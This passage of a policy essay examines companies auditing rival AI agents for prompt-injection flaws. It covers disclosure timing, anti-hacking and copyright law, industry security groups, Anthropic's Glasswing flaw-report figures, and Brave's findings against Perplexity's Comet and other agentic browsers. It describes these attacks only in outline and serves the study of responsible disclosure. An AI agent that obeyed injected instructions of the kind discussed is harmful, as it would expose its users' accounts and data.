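The two findings can both be true because Arora and colleagues studied what happens when several vendors have the same flaw, while Jo counted all the competitors in a market, whether or not they shared a flaw. For AI agents, this suggests that publishing tests of several rivals at once, as some independent researchers do, may put more pressure on vendors than auditing a single competitor.

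Jo also found that vendors patched about 50 days sooner when a flaw became public on the programme's normal schedule instead of later. But the programmes often published after the patch came out, so quick patches could have led to timely publication, rather than deadlines speeding up the patches.

Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016) provides only limited evidence about the effect of publicity. It reanalyses data that a team including Arora and Telang released on flaws from 2001 to 2003. It concludes that patches took 35% longer when only the vendor knew about the flaw, or 63% longer in a revised model. But both models explain little of the variation. Also, in this type of model, a positive coefficient like the one it reports normally means that private reports led to faster patches, so the conclusion may be backwards.

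When two vendors share code, even a fast patch from one can leave the other's users exposed. *The Attack of the Clones* looked at 80 flaws in code shared by two applications. The two patches for each flaw came out a median of 11 days apart, and 118 days apart in the worst case.

These figures don't apply directly to AI agents. Competition can't speed up a fix by 52 days when the flaws in the table of cases that were fixed took at most 19 days to fix. Most of the older flaws were in software that users had to update, so attackers could learn about a flaw from its patch. A vendor that changes an agent on its own servers reveals much less, which weakens the threat of disclosure. The date of the first patch is also a poor measure of success against prompt injection. Perplexity's first fix, for example, came in two days but didn't work.

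Finding flaws may not make software safer. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla couldn't rule out that people keep finding flaws in a given program at a constant rate for years. If so, each fix barely reduces the number left for attackers. The same may be true of prompt injections if vendors block one wording at a time, so audits are more valuable when they lead to limits on what an agent can do.

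### Contracts and laws that discourage audits

Many audits begin with the reporter signing up as a customer and accepting the vendor's terms of service. Anthropic's terms ban using its service to build a competing product, and it cited them when it cut off OpenAI's access in 2025. It still allowed safety tests, but a rival that finds a flaw through such a test and then avoids it in its own agent has arguably used the service to improve a competing product.

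Vendors may also suspect a tester of distillation. A safety test can involve thousands of automated conversations, which may look to the vendor much like someone collecting training data. Security tests of an agent raise less suspicion because they usually need hundreds of attempts rather than millions. A rival could reduce suspicion further by registering a test account and promising to delete the outputs, much as OpenAI and Anthropic considered doing in the agreement they abandoned in 2026.

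Anti-hacking law is a separate problem. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids access to a computer without authorisation. Since 2022, the Justice Department has told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, which it defines as accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a flaw. A company that also wants to improve or promote its own product might not meet this definition. The policy also doesn't stop the vendor from suing.

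US copyright law also forbids getting around technical locks on software. An exemption for good-faith security research expires unless the Copyright Office renews it. *Policy Pulse* reports that petitions to renew it for 2027 to 2030 were due in August 2026, and that Latvia was consulting that month on legal protection for researchers. A company that tests products in several countries can't assume one country's protection applies in another.

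A vendor's promise of safe harbor helps, but it covers only the vendor's own systems. Brave's demonstration against Perplexity's Comet also involved Reddit and Gmail, and Perplexity couldn't give permission for those. Researchers can reduce the risk by using their own accounts and harmless data. Vendors could also state that the promise covers competitors, so that a rival doesn't have to guess whether its motives count as good faith.

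Companies run less risk of breaking competition law if they report flaws to each other and make their own decisions than if they agree on when to release products or promise never to publish each other's flaws. A group that shares reports can reduce this risk by not discussing prices, customers or release plans.

### Industry groups that share security information

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to work together on safety. In 2025 the Forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities and threats. Members can therefore warn each other without publishing the details, which is useful if the same attack works on several models. But outsiders can't see what members share or whether anyone fixes the flaws. Perplexity and Brave also weren't among the founders.

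The same companies and others had also joined a broader group, the Coalition for Secure AI. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and others launch AI cybersecurity consortium* (2024) reports that the coalition's founders also included Anthropic and that it operates under OASIS, a non-profit that develops open-source software projects.

In July 2026 NVIDIA launched a group with different members, the Open Secure AI Alliance. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names* reports that nearly 40 companies had joined, but not Google, Anthropic or OpenAI. The member list in NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* has since grown to more than 100. It includes Microsoft, GitHub, Perplexity, Mozilla, Check Point and Zenity, but not Google, Anthropic, OpenAI or Brave.

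The Alliance aims to fix and disclose vulnerabilities using open technology, meaning models and tools that anyone can inspect and run. It also has a political aim, since NVIDIA uses the announcement to argue against blanket restrictions on open models. This may help explain why Anthropic and OpenAI, which mostly sell access to closed models, stayed out.

The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* presents a plan, drafted by some members and modelled on aviation, for organisations to learn in confidence from each other's AI security incidents and near misses. Confidentiality could encourage companies to admit failures they would never publish, but it would do less for users who need to know about a specific flaw. Such a system can therefore supplement security advisories but not replace them.

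None of these groups is known to audit members' agents or to set a common deadline for fixing flaws. Brave still has to contact Perplexity directly to report a flaw.

### AI-generated reports and shorter embargoes

A rival's report is useful only if someone at the vendor reads it, and AI tools have greatly increased the number of reports. In April 2026 Jeremy Stanley, who coordinates vulnerability reports for large open-source projects, posted *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* to oss-security, a public mailing list. He wrote that the projects' processes were "bursting at the seams". Handling so many reports in private led to accidents that broke embargoes, and some developers were pasting secret reports into public AI services to get help.

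Stanley was tempted to assume that anyone could rediscover a flaw found with AI, and to make such reports public as soon as they arrived so that more people could help with the fixes. Dahlman (2026) replied that how easily others can rediscover a flaw depends on how much it cost to find. A flaw that a small model finds on a home computer is easy to rediscover, but one that took tens of thousands of dollars of computing may not be. Dahlman added that dropping embargoes interrupts developers more often without reducing the work.

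Other colleagues told Stanley that AI providers promise in some business contracts not to learn from customers' prompts, and that new data takes about six months to reach a model. Stanley decided to use embargoes only for cases that need them.

The argument continued in May, when an account called ROI AI wrote that public reports help attackers and put maintainers under time pressure. Jacob Bachmeyer replied that secrecy can delay a patch, and protects nobody if an attacker finds the same flaw with the same tool. Another participant pointed out that maintainers of the Linux kernel and of several widely used internet servers seemed to share Stanley's view.

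Prompt injections are a difficult case for both sides. They can be easy to rediscover, which favours a short embargo, but they are also easy to copy once published. A short embargo followed by a report that omits the attack text limits both risks.

Project Glasswing shows how many flaw reports AI searches can produce. Anthropic started it in April 2026 so that selected partners could use its Mythos model to search critical software for flaws. Anthropic also searches open-source projects itself and reports the flaws it finds. Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for 2 November.

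| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Patched | 629 |

Anthropic calls human checking "the rate limiting step". It sent 3,225 of the reports to maintainers without the usual outside check. Maintainers had patched about 12% of all reported flaws, up from 6% in May, when Openwall (2026) recorded 97 patches for 1,596 reports.

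VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) and Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) both give a much lower figure of 217 fixes. According to Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026), 217 is the number of findings marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, while the total of 629 includes every flaw for which maintainers have released a patch. The higher number is the better measure of repairs, but most of the reported flaws remain unpatched by either count.

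VulnCheck's criticism of the reports' quality is harder to answer. VulnCheck says the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner as not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity, and had yet to decide on the other nine. Anthropic counts 94.2% of checked findings as real, but that figure includes duplicates and flaws that the maintainer is unlikely to fix. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, adds that Claude rated 91.5% of findings as high or critical, while maintainers gave only 51.3% of the same findings those ratings.

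Anthropic's May update, quoted by skybrian-links, says that some maintainers asked the company to slow down and that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. The true average is probably longer, because maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported by then, and the slower fixes weren't finished. Even so, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports that Anthropic plans a 30-day disclosure period for high- and critical-severity flaws from January 2027.

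To try to reduce the work for maintainers, Anthropic's free scanner for open-source projects sends proposed fixes with its reports (Gooding, 2026, *Anthropic Gives Open Source Maintainers a Fast Track to Mythos Vulnerability Findings*). These fixes help if they are right, but someone still has to check them.

Glasswing mostly concerns ordinary software, but the same problem could affect rival audits. A company with a strong model could send a competitor thousands of plausible reports, whether or not it meant to cause trouble. Vendors under that pressure will probably filter more aggressively and mistakenly reject more reports of real flaws, as Opera did with Brave's. A rival can avoid adding to the problem by reporting only flaws that a person has reproduced. Cornelißen's own, much smaller scanning service checks each finding before reporting it. According to the service, maintainers have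 fixed 80% of its 120 findings.

### Whether rival audits are marketing

Nearly everyone who publishes such findings has something to sell. Cornelißen points out that even VulnCheck, which asks whether Glasswing was an "overhyped marketing campaign", sells vulnerability data.

A flaw can be real even if the company reporting it profits, and the vendor can check by repeating the attack. Opera disputed the severity of Brave's finding and OpenAI disputed the importance of NVIDIA's, but neither said the attack had failed. Publicity also gives companies a reason to do security research that might not happen otherwise. Brave found a working attack on Perplexity's Comet even though Perplexity had already hired Trail of Bits to test the browser.

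Brave also gave up some publicity for the sake of users. Opera asked for more time when Brave was about to publish its posts on Comet and Fellou, so Brave left out the flaw in Opera's Neon browser. Opera then announced that flaw eight days before Brave's post about it. A company interested only in attention would probably have refused Opera's request. But Brave's restraint had limits, because it published the flaws in Comet and Fellou without a recorded fix for either.

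The charge that these audits are marketing is stronger when it concerns what companies choose to test and how they describe it. Brave hasn't published results for its own agent against the attacks it used on others. Chaikin and Sahib call the danger from agentic browsers "terrifying" just before explaining why privacy makes Brave a good choice. Readers can trust that an attack worked and still doubt that the rival's product is worse than the reporting company's.

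A company that audits a rival's agent could answer doubts about its fairness by running the same tests on its own agent and publishing both results. It could also let the rival check the write-up for errors, as Brave did with Mozilla. OpenAI and Anthropic came closest to a fair comparison in 2025, when each published some tests in which the other's models did better than its own.
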